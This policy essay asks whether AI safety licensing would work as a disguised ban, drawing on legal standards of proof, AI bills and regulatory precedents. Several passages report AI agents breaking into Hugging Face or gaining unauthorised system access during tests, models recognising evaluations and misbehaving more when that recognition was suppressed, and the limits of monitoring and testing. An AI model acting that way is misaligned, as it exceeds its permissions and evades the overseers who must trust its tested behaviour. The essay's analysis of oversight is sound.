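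How well the remedy proposed by Stanovsky and colleagues would work also depends on the harm. They would require a human to oversee every decision an AI makes in high-risk uses such as medical devices, and would put warning labels on low-risk products. Human oversight could catch a bad diagnosis, but it would not help with bioweapons, where the human user is the danger, or with a system that can deceive its overseer.

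### Vouching for the model itself

Trust arguments have to deal with that last case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR read unredacted material for this report and for its successor on Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence for Opus 4.6 generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also allowed some scrutiny. They joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their own companies, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

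Anthropic's risk ratings then rose as its models became more capable. Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for earlier models, and warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. By August its rating had risen from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic set out its reasons in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), as a chain of eight claims about misalignment, meaning goals or habits that a model's developers did not intend. The company thought it unlikely that its models could covertly undermine oversight, and very unlikely that they had undetected severe misalignment across all situations. Some of the supporting claims are weaker. From its experiments with deliberately harmful training, Anthropic concluded only that undetected misalignment was "somewhat unlikely", and it thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely"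 to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. It also acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they grow. The report includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which is hard to count as independent.

METR's October review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. A regulator would not need the applicant's permission to publish, but a company whose licence depended on its report might be less frank. Mowshowitz, initially sceptical of these reports, noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed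 alarming facts.

Models also misbehaved outside the reports. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR found in an investigation that August. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the tests, so the incidents don't show how its public products would behave. But because the models caused harm without any hidden long-term plan, a developer could not show that a model is safe just by ruling out such plans.

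Tests of a model's character are also less reliable when the model notices them. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked during Anthropic's evaluations that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Critics of the requirement can point out that the model's good behaviour depended partly on its belief that it was in a test, while supporters can reply that researchers were able to detect that belief and correct for it.

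Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might eventually let developers do this routinely. The field has advanced since 2024, when Wasil and colleagues conceded that it could add little to a safety case. By December 2026 Anthropic was running monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is also growing. Lindsey noted that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less of what the model is doing.

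### What developers can show now

Developers could already support a fair number of claims to a regulator who accepted less than certainty. The maker of a narrow tool, such as translation software, can measure how often it fails in ordinary use. The developer of a weaker general-purpose model can show that it gives an amateur no real help with a biological weapon, by having experts try hard to get that help. Any developer can show that it runs particular filters, has secured its model against theft and can shut the model down, since an auditor can inspect all of these. Anthropic's eleven-month gap is a reason to have an auditor check such claims, but it doesn't show that supporting them is impossible.

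Competent people disagree about the safety claims that matter most for the leading models of late 2026. These include claims that filters will hold against determined attackers, that the models cannot help a skilled team create a new weapon, that AI is not dangerously accelerating AI research, and that present models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic offered real evidence for the last claim, and METR took that evidence seriously, but the case depends on the models being unable to deceive their testers, which becomes harder to argue with each generation. Whether a developer could meet the requirement on these points would depend on how strict the regulator was.

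Nobody can show that a system far more capable than its testers would stay under human control, or that a general-purpose model will never contribute to serious harm. Nor can anyone give a defensible figure, such as 1 in 100,000, for the risk of losing control. If a law required any of these, the critics would be right that no developer could comply for the systems it covered. But developers could meet a law that addressed a particular harm and accepted strong but incomplete evidence, at least for models that fail well-designed tests of the dangerous ability. Anthropic can no longer use such failures as evidence that its best models are safe with respect to known biological weapons, so its case for them has to rest on safeguards.

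## How much proof the law's wording demands

A legislature's choice of words partly determines how strict a regulator can be. American law already has a set of phrases for how much someone must show. The table lists seven of them in rough order from weakest to strongest.

| Standard | What an AI developer would have to show | Who loses if the evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | It took the precautions that a sensible company would take | In a negligence suit, the person suing, who has to prove carelessness |
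| No unreasonable risk | Whatever danger remains is acceptable, given the benefits and the cost of reducing it | In a dispute over a car recall, the government, which has to prove the defect |
| Reasonable assurance | Sound evidence, short of certainty, supports its claim of safety | The maker of a high-risk medical device, who needs approval before selling it |
| Reasonable certainty of no harm | Competent scientists are confident that the expected use will hurt nobody | The maker of a food additive |
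| Clear and convincing evidence | Its safety claim is highly probable | Whoever bears the burden, such as a company trying to overturn a rival's patent |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No sensible person would still doubt its safety claim | The prosecutor in a criminal trial, but the developer under the duty that Akash discussed |
| No risk | The system cannot contribute to harm at all | The developer, whatever evidence it brings |

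The order is only rough because the phrases describe two different things. "No unreasonable risk" and "no risk" set how much danger the law tolerates, while "clear and convincing" and "beyond reasonable doubt" set how sure the judge has to be. One law could require proof beyond reasonable doubt that a model will cause fewer than a hundred deaths, and another could require a developer to show only that the model will more likely than not cause none. The second law has the lower standard of proof, but developers might find it much harder to satisfy.

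Ball prefers a weaker standard than any in the table. In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, he told Tegmark that companies should be free to release new technology unless they act recklessly or with gross negligence, which is worse than ordinary carelessness.

### Statements about parts

Ball objected largely to the wording of Tegmark's licence. "You can't prove a negative," he said, pointing out that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for positive statements about parts instead. An aircraft maker must buy its engines from suppliers that meet set standards, some of which concern the supplier itself, such as how information moves through the business and who is responsible for risk.

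Tegmark agreed with this description but said that the government also wants a figure for the whole aircraft, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure. Both were right. American rules for large airliners require any failure that would bring the plane down to be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody flies a prototype for that long, so manufacturers measure how often each part fails and calculate how often enough of them would fail together to cause a crash.

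That calculation does not work for flight software, because programming mistakes don't cause failures at a steady rate the way a worn bearing does. The FAA therefore accepts evidence about how engineers wrote and tested the code. The engineers trace each requirement to a test, and for the most critical code they show that every condition in every decision can change the outcome on its own.

A legislature could write an AI law in the same terms, requiring particular filters, protection against theft and a working shutdown procedure. Developers can already show that they have these, so the law would not be a ban. But it might not make anyone much safer. Standards for turbine blades reduce crashes because investigators have spent decades tracing crashes to turbine blades and other parts, and AI regulators have no comparable record.

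Ball accepts that standards have to wait for a record of experience. In the usual American sequence, he said, companies build a technology, courts deal with the early harms, and standards follow. He thought regulators who wrote standards without that experience would produce unrealistic ones, and he expected AI standards to develop over the next decade or longer. When Tegmark asked whether that meant after superintelligence, Ball said, "maybe, yes." Tegmark considers that too late because he thinks there may be no chance to learn from the first serious mistake.

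### The Delaney Clause

A law's wording alone can create a ban, even when the regulator would like to approve a product. In 1958 the US Congress began requiring makers of food additives to show that their products were safe before selling them. The House committee behind the law explained that this meant a reasonable certainty of no harm, since nobody could remove every possible doubt. But Congress also added the Delaney Clause, under which no additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals at any dose.

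A company could not win approval for such an additive even by showing that customers would swallow a tiny fraction of the amount that harmed laboratory rats, because the dose did not matter under the clause. Over the following decades toxicologists tested more chemicals in animals, and chemists learned to detect much smaller traces in food, so the clause covered more substances than it had in 1958.

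Regulators tried to read an exception for trivial risks into the law. The FDA did so for two dyes under a matching clause on colourings, putting the lifetime cancer risk from one of them at no more than 1 in 19 billion. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the exception in 1987. Pesticide residues that became concentrated during processing counted as additives, so a residue that was legal on a fresh tomato could be illegal in ketchup. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would tolerate residues whose cancer risk was negligible, and it later refused on that ground to withdraw its approval of four pesticides.

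Environmental and labour groups sued, and in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against the EPA. The judges held that the law allowed no exception and that only Congress could create one. They did not question the agency's estimate that the risk was tiny.

In 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause and required a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from them. In practice, the EPA usually accepts a lifetime cancer risk of up to about one in a million. The burden of proof stayed with manufacturers, but they could now meet it with evidence about doses and diets. The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 because it caused cancer in male rats, while stating that the dye does not cause cancer in humans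 through the same mechanism.

The episode supports the critics' claim that a safety standard can work as a prohibition, but the prohibition was narrow. The clause applied only to substances found to cause cancer, and thousands of other additives stayed on the market. An AI law with a similar clause might bar any model that had ever helped someone build a weapon in a test, even slightly. The history also suggests a remedy, since Congress ended the ban on these pesticides by changing the level of risk the law tolerated, without shifting the burden of proof to the government.

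### How much testing a number requires

A legislature can avoid vague phrases by setting a number, and a developer can then work out with simple statistics how much evidence it needs. Suppose a law says that a filter against weapons questions may fail in at most 1% of attempts. The developer runs *n* independent trials, and the filter stops every one. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the highest *p* at which that chance is still at least 5%, which is very close to 3/*n*.

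A developer with 300 clean trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the filter fails no more than 1% of the time. Showing a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million. With one failure in *n* trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing the 1% limit takes roughly 470 trials instead of 300.

Under the same formula, tightening the limit can add far more testing than demanding more confidence. To be slightly more sure than not that the 1% limit is met, a judge would need about 70 clean trials. To be 99% sure, the judge would need about 460, which is less than seven times as many. Tightening the limit from 1% to one in a million multiplies the testing by 10,000. Courts do not turn their standards of proof into percentages, so the comparison is loose. Still, critics who object to the word "proof" may be objecting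 to the part of the requirement that adds less testing.

Software can easily run 3 million attacks on a filter, but the trial has to match the harm specified in the law. Wasil and colleagues' example limit of 1 in 100,000 is for a catastrophe, and testing it directly would take about 300,000 releases of the model without a catastrophe. Like aircraft makers, the developer would have to build up the overall figure from figures for each part of the risk, such as how often the filter fails and how often a user who gets past it could succeed. Experts could at least argue about those figures for weapons, but nobody knows most of them for a model that escapes human control.

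The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testing ten thousand rewordings of one question provides little more evidence than testing the question once. The assumption fails more seriously when a system can recognise a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it notices a test, and it notices 99% of them. Only one trial in a hundred provides evidence about its conduct elsewhere, so 3 million clean trials provide only as much evidence as 30,000, and the developer can support a limit of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. If the model notices every test, no number of clean trials can support any limit.

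The tester would not know which of these cases applied. The trials would also tend to succeed or fail together, because whatever revealed one trial as a test, such as an implausible company name, would probably reveal the others that shared it. More trials of the same kind would only make the figure look more precise. A numerical limit is therefore reasonable for translation errors, and workable for filters if the testers are inventive, but testing alone cannot show that a model meets such a limit for deliberate misconduct.

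### What the AI texts require

American legislators have mostly asked for much less proof. The table compares five texts, including early and late versions of two of them: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and a federal draft that Anthropic circulated in 2026.

| Text | What the developer must do | What the government must prove to act |
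|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early drafts (2024) | Rule out dangerous abilities, or adopt safeguards that give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | That the developer fell short |
| SB 1047, final version (2024) | Take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | That the developer was careless |
| SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | That the developer broke one of these rules |
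| RAISE, as first passed (2025) | Adopt appropriate safeguards, and release nothing that creates an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | That the safeguards or the release broke this rule |
| RAISE, as amended | Much the same as under SB 53 | That the developer broke one of these rules |
| Hawley-Blumenthal (2025) | Submit the model for federal testing before release | That the developer did not take part |
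| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Let an independent evaluator check its models | That a catastrophe is foreseeable and imminent |

None of them requires a developer to convince a regulator that its model is safe before releasing it.

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any company was then known to have used. The first draft required a developer to consider before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which a later draft renamed a "limited duty exemption". According to Weil (2024), *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the May version required the developer to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had certain hazardous abilities or might plausibly develop them. These included giving substantial help with weapons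 of mass destruction or with cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million in damage. A developer that reached a wrong conclusion reasonably and in good faith would not have broken the law.

Developers that could not rule out such abilities could instead protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety plan that gave reasonable assurance against catastrophe. They also had to avoid training a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Later drafts added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty."

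People on Twitter nevertheless said the bill would ban open-source AI, all AI, or all technology "more complicated than a toaster", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a blog post that found the bill much better than its reputation. The claim about all AI was plainly wrong, given the second route and the size threshold. The claim about open-source AI had more basis, because a company that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot later control how people modify it. Weil, who supported the bill, accepted that the bill might substantially inhibit open-source development.

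Weil complained that the bill required too little. The state's attorney general would have had to prove that a company's plan did not provide reasonable assurance, which Weil thought would be extraordinarily difficult when nobody had yet thought of a better plan. Because the state bore the burden of proof, the immature science of AI safety would mostly have protected developers under SB 1047, whereas critics of affirmative requirements say it would stop every developer. Weil wanted developers to pay for any catastrophe their models caused, however careful they had been.

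In August 2024 Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take reasonable care. He also dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and perjury charges for false statements. Companies already owe the public reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the bill's main additions were now paperwork, an annual outside audit and a public official's power to sue.

Opposition eased only a little. Anthropic, which had asked for several of the changes, now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed it and said the federal government should make such rules. In late August, Fortune (2024) reported that much of the technology industry still found the bill too burdensome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and could give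 the public a false sense of security. He did not object that the standard of proof was too high.

The legal scholar Peter Salib offers one explanation for this stubborn opposition. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025), he argues that opponents of SB 1047 and RAISE rely on objections that would apply to any law. For instance, the lawyer Kevin Frazier complained that RAISE used ambiguous terms, that the attorney general had limited resources, that the fines were too small for large companies and too large for small ones, and that there might not be enough auditors. None of these objections depends on whether a developer can show that its model is safe, so changing the standard of proof does not answer them.

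In the version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025, the strictest duty barred a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could sue for $10 million to $30 million. *The Wrong Fix*, a critical essay from the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, warned that when someone misused a model, its developer "would have to prove they were not responsible", an "impossible burden". That gets the burden backwards, since private parties could not sue under the act and the attorney general would have had to prove the violation.

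A more reasonable version of the essay's worry is that a company facing a large fine and a phrase as vague as "unreasonable risk" might hold back a model that a court would have allowed. That worry would be stronger for the leading models of late 2026, because their developers can no longer say the models lack the dangerous knowledge. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it close to California's newer law, and the legislators later removed the prohibition on release.

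The newer law, SB 53, which Wiener wrote after the veto and Newsom signed in September 2025, drops the duty to prevent catastrophe. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED noted. A developer can still release a model when the evidence of its safety is thin. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks so that legislators can write better rules later.

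This change won over opponents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." Ball supported it too, but he had also become more worried about catastrophic risks in the meantime, so the milder wording was not the only reason. New York and Illinois followed California's example. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so the phrase "ban in disguise" does not fit any of them.

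Milder proposals also draw complaints. Ball and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, proposed mandatory independent audits in the *New York Times*. *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile commentary in The Dossier, called the plan a "textbook regulatory moat" that would crush small companies. This is an objection to the cost of compliance, which opponents can raise against almost any rule. A rule is a disguised ban only if competent developers cannot meet its standard.

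The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, looks more like a ban than the state laws do. Introduced in September 2025, it would forbid anyone to deploy a model above SB 1047's computing threshold without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to give the department whatever it needed, which could include the model and its training data. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated could still release a model that did badly. The bill also requires the department to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress, so a pass mark could come later.

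### When the government has to prove the danger

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would require the government to prove that a model is dangerous before blocking it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department would present its case to a federal judge in Washington, and that no other agency could suspend the model.

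The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model on the market. The draft also does not let the department set a standard for what counts as safe.

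In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for binding regulation and likened AI to cars, aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Quartz (2026). Of the three, the draft resembles only car regulation. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government has to establish a defect before it can force a recall, whereas makers of aircraft and medicines have to satisfy a regulator before they sell anything.

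If evaluators cannot tell whether a new model would escape its developer's control, an affirmative safety requirement would keep the model off the market, while Anthropic's draft would let it stay on. The critics' argument that nobody can measure the risk well enough to show that a model is safe also counts against the draft. If they are right, the Commerce Department will rarely be able to show that a catastrophe is imminent, and its power to block models may have little practical effect.

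Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, accepted part of this point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his reply that the standard must not be so strict that the government can never use the power in a real emergency. Cimino also said that courts should apply a meaningful standard because officials could abuse the power to halt a model, and he compared the draft with emergency action on workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that workplace regulators can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer, and that they deal with ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards.

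The backlash put Anthropic on the defensive, Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, and the company promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. It did not promise to change the burden of proof, though Cimino said discussion of that point would continue. Under Mowshowitz's alternative, the government would still have to justify a lasting halt, but a company could not keep selling a suspect model during the legal dispute. A legislature could do this by setting a low standard of proof for an emergency halt of a few weeks and a higher one for extending it.

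## How regulators apply the same words

A legislature can choose a moderate standard and still end up with something close to a ban, because officials decide how much evidence is enough and how long to spend reviewing it. One reviewer might accept a month of testing as "reasonable assurance", while another asks for three years. Regulators of crops, reactors and chemicals have applied moderate standards for decades, so their records are some evidence of how far practice can differ from the text.

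### Why reviewers lean towards caution

Suppose a reviewer has to decide on a model that would probably speed up medical research but might help someone attack a power grid. If the reviewer approves it and the attack happens, journalists and members of Congress will demand to know why. If the reviewer asks for another year of tests, some patients will miss a treatment that hasn't been invented yet, and they won't know the delay was the reason. Even a conscientious reviewer therefore has a reason to ask for more evidence than the law requires.

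This pressure is weaker before anything has gone wrong. When the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, it left much of the safety analysis to Boeing's own staff. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months and stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new plane. The written safety standard was the same before and after the crashes. If an AI regulator begins work before any comparable disaster, its reviewers could be more lenient than critics expect at first, and much stricter after the first serious accident.

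Officials can also tighten a standard through guidance. Statutes are short, so agency staff publish documents explaining what evidence they expect. An applicant may legally ignore most guidance, but must then convince the same staff that its own method is as good. In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, Ball called this "soft law" and complained that it pushes companies towards some technologies and away from others. Guidance also helps applicants know what will satisfy the regulator.

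Officials can also block a product by taking too long to decide. If they never decide, they never have to defend a refusal, and the applicant has no decision to appeal. The maker of a product that will sell for twenty years can survive a year's delay, but a frontier model may be out of date within a year, so its developer could lose most of the model's value.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

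The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops without passing a law against them. Under a 1990 directive, a company applied to one national government. If another government objected to the crop, the European Commission had to draft a decision and put it to a committee of national representatives, and then to ministers if the committee did not support it. If the ministers failed to act within three months, the Commission had to adopt its own draft, so on paper a deadlock among governments could not delay an application forever.

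The EU approved several genetically modified crops in April 1998, but after October of that year it approved no genetically modified plants until May 2004. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would hold up new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. Together they had enough votes to deny any proposal the majority it needed. The Commission could have pushed approvals through after a deadlock, but it often did not submit its drafts, even when the EU's scientific advisers had found no reason to refuse.

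The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. The EU replied that it had no moratorium and that each application had run into its own difficulties. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, and that officials had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 applications it examined. The panel objected that officials had not finished their reviews, and it did not accept that they could wait for better legislation. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe or order the EU to approve them.

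The first approval after the gap, in May 2004, was for importing a type of sweet corn as food. The Commission used its power to decide after ministers failed to agree. The EU has since approved dozens of modified crops for import, but more than 25 years after its approval in 1998, one insect-resistant maize was still the only modified crop that European farmers could plant. Pioneer applied in 2001 to have its own maize approved for planting, and in 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. The ruling led to a vote by ministers the following February, but 19 of the 28 governments opposed the proposal, and the maize did not reach the fields.

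This record supports the critics' fear of regulators more than their argument about evidence. The crop companies had evidence that the official scientists accepted, but governments blocked them for other reasons. A developer with a perfect safety case could also be blocked if politicians voted on each model.

### Nuclear reactors in the United States

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires reactors to give "adequate protection" to public health and safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies this by asking for "reasonable assurance" that a plant will not endanger the public. This wording is moderate, and a federal court accepted in 1987 that adequate protection does not mean zero risk.

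The Act does not require a company to show a meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years before it may start building, though Tegmark told Ball that this is "what the law actually says". In 1986 the NRC adopted a policy statement with goals for the risk of death among a plant's neighbours, and its staff use core damage once in 10,000 years of operation as a benchmark for meeting them. Applicants for the combined licences that the NRC introduced in 1989 must describe their risk calculations, but no rule requires them to meet the benchmark. It is an example of what Ball calls soft law, but it is useful because designers can compare their calculations with it. Westinghouse estimated that its AP1000 reactor would suffer core damage roughly once in 2 million years.

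NRC staff also examine particular systems in detail, so a company with a good risk estimate is not free to design as it likes, as Tegmark suggested it would be. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour to get its first design through the review.

According to President Trump's May 2025 executive order on the NRC, companies completed 133 of the reactors that regulators authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since. The NRC authorised no new power reactor between 1978 and 2012. Critics blame the regulator, which issued many new requirements after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Companies had to redesign half-built plants while paying interest on the money they had borrowed.

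But growth in electricity demand had also slowed, from about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis to well under half that afterwards. Utilities no longer needed all the plants they had ordered, and they began cancelling orders before the accident. More recent projects are better evidence because the NRC approved them. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed 14 large reactors. Companies finished two of these, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, about seven years late and for more than twice the original estimate. They abandoned two others in South Carolina in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and did not seriously start on the remaining ten. NuScale also had NRC approval but lost its first customers in 2023 because the price of its electricity had risen.

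The obstacle for these projects was cost, not refusal of a licence. The regulator could still be partly responsible, since safety rules add to the cost of a reactor and some companies may never have applied. But competent applicants could get a licence, so American reactor licensing was not a de facto ban in the sense that the European moratorium was.

The NRC has since sped up its reviews under the same safety standard. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. The May 2025 order called for final decisions on new reactors within 18 months. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. NRC staff planned a 27-month review but finished in about 18 months, and the commissioners authorised the construction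 permit in March 2026. TerraPower still needs a separate licence to run the plant.

NRC staff may have sped up reviews by cutting steps that never contributed to safety. But they may also be asking fewer questions because they fear for their jobs after Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. An outsider cannot tell from the speed of a permit which explanation is correct, and may not be able to for years.

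### New chemicals

Before 2016, an American company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, and could start if the agency had not intervened by then. The EPA says it made formal safety findings on only about a fifth of these chemicals. Since Congress changed the law in June 2016, the agency has had to make a finding on every new chemical before the company can start. To approve a chemical without restrictions, the EPA must usually find that it is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", without counting its economic benefits. If there is too little evidence to decide, the agency must restrict the chemical until it has more.

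Congress kept the 90-day deadline, which the EPA can extend to 180 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in February 2023 that the EPA had typically finished its reviews within 90 days less than 10% of the time. It blamed the delays partly on poor workforce planning. In January 2025 the GAO found that the review programme still had no systematic way of managing its performance.

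When the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the applicant's fee, which is at most tens of thousands of dollars, but the company still can't sell the chemical until the agency decides. Before 2016, the company could go ahead if the deadline passed without a decision. Hundreds of new chemicals have still got through, so the delays fall well short of a ban. They may also harm safety, since a manufacturer tired of waiting can keep using an older chemical that nobody reviewed under the new rules.

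A slow review process can still be lenient. In 2021 several EPA scientists complained that managers were pressing them to play down the dangers of new chemicals, and the agency's inspector general later found that managers had retaliated against some of the scientists. Pressure to clear a backlog can lead officials to approve things they should have stopped, which is a serious objection to using deadlines alone to fix slow reviews.

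### Wording and application together

The table sorts these cases, along with the Delaney Clause on additives that cause cancer, by the wording of the rule and by how officials or judges applied it.

| | Moderate application | Strict application |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict wording** | The Delaney Clause from 1988 to 1992, while the EPA tolerated negligible cancer risks | The Delaney Clause after judges rejected that exception in 1992 |
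| **Moderate wording** | EU imports of modified crops since 2004; the review of TerraPower's reactor | EU approvals of modified crops from 1998 to 2004; American reviews of new chemicals since 2016, through delay; American reactor licensing after 1979, according to the NRC's critics |

Each rule can move across its row without any change to the statute. Anyone can check an AI bill's wording by reading it, but the claim that officials would apply a moderate bill as a ban is a prediction about people, so critics have to support it with evidence about the agency, its staff and whoever can overrule them. In the lower right-hand corner, governments blocked the crops on purpose, while the chemicals programme lacked the staff and management to keep up.

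### From catastrophe to job losses

Ball feared that a regulator set up to prevent catastrophe would end up protecting jobs, partly because AI is a general-purpose technology. He thought the regulator would need either very broad authority or a very narrow remit, and doubted that democratic politics would let the remit stay narrow. He also thought that officials asked to list the dangers of a new technology overstate them because they forget that society adapts. He said that someone shown today's AI tools five years earlier would have guessed that no software engineers would be left by now.

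Tegmark's account of who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* makes the prediction more plausible. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried about losing control of the technology. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders worried that workers would come to depend on handouts from the government or a few people in San Francisco. Religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity. A regulator created through this coalition's efforts would hear from all of them.

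Tegmark's suggestion of starting with one narrow test, about overthrowing the government, does not answer Ball's objection, because Ball was worried about the "broader political discussion" that Tegmark expected to follow.

A narrow remit has lasted better for American reactors than for European modified crops. Since 2015, EU law has let national governments keep modified crops out of their fields for reasons such as farm policy or socio-economic impact, even if the scientific review finds no danger, and 17 of the 28 member countries soon opted out. That is close to what Ball predicted. American reactor regulators have mostly kept to safety and the environment. The Atomic Energy Act leaves the states to decide whether a plant makes economic sense, and the NRC does not reject reactors to protect coal miners' jobs. Its remit widened in 1971, when a federal court required its predecessor to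 comply fully with a general environmental law and assess harms such as warm water discharged into rivers. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the NRC did not have to consider the psychological distress of people near Three Mile Island before letting the plant's undamaged reactor restart.

The difference is probably that elected ministers vote on European crops and may consider any public complaint, while the NRC works under a statute whose limits a court can enforce. Ball would therefore have much less reason to worry if an AI statute contained a short list of harms. Congress could still add to the list, but it would have to do so openly.

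In July, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) published a version of his bill that would create an "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board". The bill covers models that are very good at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, public health or safety, or "national economic security". The last phrase only helps decide which models the bill covers, and Warner probably had in mind things like attacks on banks. But a lobbyist for a threatened industry could argue that it includes a model that puts millions of people out of work. Deleting the phrase would not weaken the bill much.

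### Licensing without a licensing law

The US government came close to licensing AI models in 2026. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, floated FDA-style approval for them, but after pushback the final order, which President Trump issued in June, was milder than an earlier draft, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The order covers voluntary model reviews, and an analysis in Just Security, a legal journal, points to a clause stating that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Another Just Security article argued that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme that had no basis in a statute.

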